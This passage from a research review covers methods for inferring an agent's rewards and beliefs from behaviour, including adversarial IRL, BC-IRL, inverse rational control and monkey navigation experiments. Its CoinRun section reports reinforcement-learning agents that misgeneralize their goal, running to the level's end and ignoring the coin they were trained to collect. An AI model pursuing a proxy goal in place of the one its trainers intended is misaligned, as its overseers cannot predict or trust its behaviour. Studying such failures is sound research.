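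*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) again assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, and concludes under that assumption that the method recovers the reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues' 2026 method relies more on demonstrations from varied environments, which can also reveal a preference for certain actions.

### Rewards that need more practice

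A reward can also seem wrong because the policy hasn't been trained on it enough. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four demonstrations to train a policy to move a point to the center of a square. Adversarial IRL gave high rewards along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low ones elsewhere, so the reward provided little guidance to a policy that started somewhere new.

Their alternative evaluates a reward by its effect on a policy. It trains the policy on the current reward for one step, measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Because the policy explores during training, the reward has to be useful away from the demonstrated paths too. In the square, the inferred reward rose smoothly toward the center from every direction.

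From new starting points, policies trained on this reward ended 0.04 from the goal on average, compared with 0.53 for adversarial IRL. But when Szot and colleagues trained policies on adversarial IRL's reward three times as much, the distance fell to 0.08. That reward had already been highest near the goal, but policies needed more training to learn to get there, so most of the reward's apparent failure was a failure of planning.

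Two rewards with nearly the same best behavior can predict different behavior from an agent with limited time to learn. Giving the agent more practice in the new environment helps an observer tell whether the inferred reward was wrong or the agent was learning slowly.

Szot and colleagues also trained a robot arm to reach targets inside a cube 20 cm wide, then tested it in larger cubes.

| What carried over to the larger cube | Success, 40 cm cube | Success, 55 cm cube |
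|---|---|---|
| Reward from BC-IRL, new policy | 100% | 76% |
| Reward from adversarial IRL, new policy | 94% | 34% |
| Cloned policy | 56% | 35% |
| Policy copied with a classifier | 58% | 37% |

Policies trained on either reward did much better than the copied policies in the medium cube, but those trained on adversarial IRL's reward lost this advantage in the largest one. Unlike the copied policies, the new policies were also trained in the larger cubes. These tests changed only the starting points and targets, so they provide little evidence about how well the rewards would work under new dynamics.

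### A coin in the wrong place

All of these experiments treat the training reward as the right answer, but that reward may not explain a trained agent's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

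The experimenters then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An observer who had watched the original levels and inferred a reward for reaching the coin would have predicted the wrong behavior, even though the agents were trained on that reward.

An agent can collect the coin by accident, because most routes to the end pass near many possible coin positions. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive, so the 59.13% is not clear evidence of partial success.

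The agents ran capably in the changed levels, so a general failure to plan or act is unlikely. They didn't train on those levels, so they had no chance to learn a new goal there. That leaves a different goal, such as moving right, or a mistaken belief, such as thinking the coin is always next to the end wall.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent wanted to reach the end wall itself. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or turned back. The result also counts against the idea that the agent wanted the coin and believed the coin was at the wall.

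They also adapted the calculation by Orseau and colleagues to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. In a simple grid, it gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that headed competently for the goal's old location, and 7% to a policy that had memorized one route and behaved randomly when started elsewhere.

In the original levels, the coin was always at the end, so agents could earn the same reward by pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the failure and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. More varied training environments therefore help an agent learn the intended goal, much as varied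 environments help an observer infer a goal from behavior.

### Training rewards and descriptive rewards

A *training reward* is the signal that shaped an agent. A *descriptive reward* is one that, with a suitable planner, predicts what the agent does. They can differ even when the experimenter specified the training reward perfectly. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for genetic success but left them caring more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

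In the robot experiments, Fu and colleagues disabled the legs, trained a new policy on the inferred reward, and measured how well it did by the true reward. They did not compare it to what the original expert would have done with the same injury. That expert was a fixed policy trained on four working legs, so it would probably have failed to move forward, much as the copied policy did. Even the true reward, combined with a planner that adapts to the injury, would then have predicted the expert's behavior badly.

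So these tests are most relevant to agents that can relearn. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the tests predict the result of rerunning the training process, which adapts, rather than the behavior of the frozen policy. To check a method for predicting animal behavior, an experimenter could train artificial agents, infer their rewards, change the environment, and record the same agents' behavior before and after any further learning.

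### Inferring wants and beliefs together

*Inverse rational control* is a method for jointly estimating what an agent wants and what it believes. It assumes that the agent chooses well according to its own model of the environment, which may be wrong.

Researchers have developed it mainly with the *firefly task*. A target flashes on the ground in virtual reality, and the agent uses a joystick to steer to the remembered spot and stop. The scene has no landmarks, so the agent has to use the texture of the ground moving past (*optic flow*) and its expectations of how the joystick works to estimate how far it has gone.

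Suppose a monkey believes that the joystick moves it at 1 meter per second, but the true speed is 1.25. To reach a target 4 meters away, it pushes for 4 seconds and stops at 5 meters. An observer who assumes that it knows the true speed would infer that it likes to stop 1 meter past the target. A target at 2 meters separates the two explanations, because the mistaken belief predicts a stop at 2.5 meters and the odd preference predicts 3. (This ignores any correction from optic flow.)

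Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, estimate both as follows:

1. They describe a family of possible agents with a set of parameters, θ. Some determine the reward, and others describe what the agent assumes about the dynamics and its own senses.
2. They train one neural network to act well for the whole family. Given θ and the agent's current belief about where it is, the network outputs the best action for that agent.
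3. They record the real agent's positions and actions. They can't observe what it perceives, so for a guessed θ they simulate many noisy perceptions it could have had, and work out the beliefs that would follow.
4. They score the guess by how probable it makes those perceptions and the recorded actions.
5. They adjust θ to improve the score and repeat from step 3.

The score, averaged over the simulated perceptions, is

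Σ [ln O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)], with the sum running over time steps t.

Here O is the probability of perceiving o when the true state is s, and π is the probability that an agent with belief b takes action a. The true dynamics affect where the agent goes, but the experimenter knows them, so they don't change which θ scores best.

An observer can't always infer both kinds of parameter. In the gated maze alone, an animal that loses 1 per step and knows the delay is 4 steps takes the short route on 12% of runs, and so does one that loses 2 per step and believes the delay is 3 steps. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title as Kwon and colleagues', acknowledge that the problem generally has no unique solution unless the observer restricts the possible models.

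With such restrictions, the method works well on simulated agents. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) estimated a simulated forager's parameters from 5,000 time points, and a new agent with the estimated parameters behaved much like the original. In the firefly task, Daptardar and colleagues found that the true parameters almost always fell within the 95% confidence intervals, and Kwon and colleagues' estimates were also close to the true values.

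These checks are necessary but fairly easy to pass, because the simulated agents came from the same family of models that the researchers fitted. Daptardar and colleagues note that with real data, a good fit wouldn't show that the animal belongs to that family of models.

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reports the first use of the method on real behavior. In the fitted model, the monkey valued targets straight ahead more than those to the side, and it changed how much it relied on its senses when the controls behaved unexpectedly. The second finding suggests that a model with fixed beliefs would have predicted the monkey's behavior badly after the controls changed. But both findings describe behavior the model had already been fitted to, so neither is a successful prediction.

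*Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026) drops some of these assumptions. It proposes estimating beliefs without assuming that the agent acts optimally or specifying what it is trying to minimize. This should reduce the risk of blaming the agent's beliefs for errors caused by a badly chosen reward. But without a reward, an observer has less information for predicting how the agent would respond to new dynamics.

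### The firefly task under new conditions

Other firefly experiments changed the task in ways that would make good tests of inverse rational control. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* describes monkeys and people using a joystick that sometimes moved them up to twice as fast as usual. Repeating their old movements would have taken them up to twice as far, but they adjusted their steering.

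This rules out a stored sequence of joystick movements, but it doesn't require planning. The rule "keep going until the ground has moved past by the right amount" would also work at the new speed. An experimenter could distinguish this rule from inferred goals and beliefs by removing the optic flow and changing the joystick at the same time.

In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, the experimenters made another useful change by briefly pushing two monkeys off course in the virtual scene. An observer could fit rewards and beliefs to ordinary trials, then predict where each monkey would stop after a push or with a faster joystick. The same test could first be run on the artificial agents in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, whose training reward is known. Those agents trained with a normal joystick and had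 separate tasks with faster controls and unexpected pushes.

Noel, Balzani and colleagues (2024), in *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity*, reduced the optic flow instead. With one-fiftieth as much texture on the ground, three trained monkeys stopped at about the same average locations as before. Their stopping points varied more, but the increase was only just significant (p = 0.044). The share of rewarded trials fell from 60% to 55%.

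Noel and colleagues attribute this to the monkeys' beliefs. People who haven't trained on the task tend to expect slow movement. When the texture is sparse, they rely more on this expectation, underestimate how far they have gone, and overshoot. Monkeys that have learned the correct speeds should become less precise without overshooting, which is what happened. The explanation is more convincing because it accounts for a difference between two groups that presumably both want to reach the target.

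A recent foraging study shows how to vary beliefs separately from payoffs. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers independently changed the timing of rewards and the reliability of sensory information for three freely moving monkeys. If behavior changes when only the information becomes less reliable, an observer has less reason to infer that what the monkeys want has changed.

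### Can a mistaken belief rescue any reward?

A critic could object that these extra explanations make an inferred reward impossible to refute. In the gated maze, if the animal takes the short route on 60% of runs, the observer can say it believes the delay is 1.6 steps, and if it does so on 30%, the observer can say 2.8. For every possible result, there is a believed delay that fits, and an observer who can also appeal to habits or switching rewards has even more ways to explain it.

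This is a good objection to an explanation that stops there, but a belief that the delay is 1.6 steps also affects other choices. If the experimenter replaces the long route with an open corridor of 4 steps, an animal that believes the gated route takes 4.6 steps should choose the gated route 36% of the time. If the animal instead has correct beliefs and likes the short corridor, the preference that fits the earlier results predicts 50%. The observer has to commit to the belief before this test, as with the planner.

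CoinRun shows how a defense of an inferred reward can gradually lose its content. Someone could say that the agent wants the coin and believes it is at the end wall. But the agent then runs through the wall, and they could reply that it believes the coin is always further right. An agent with that belief would behave just like one that wants to move right, so choosing between the two explanations wouldn't improve a forecast. The same is true of the agent that likes X and the perverse one that hates it.

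Some explanations that rescue an inferred reward can also be supported by evidence other than the choices they are meant to explain. To check whether an animal's wants have changed, an experimenter can offer it the food without requiring any work and see whether it eats. Eye movements may help show what an animal believes. In the experiment by Noel and colleagues, the monkeys' eyes followed the hidden target's changing position as they steered, with either amount of optic flow. If a monkey stops in the wrong place and is looking at the spot where it stopped, it probably misjudged where the target was. If it is still looking at the target's true location, a mistaken belief about the target is a much less likely explanation.
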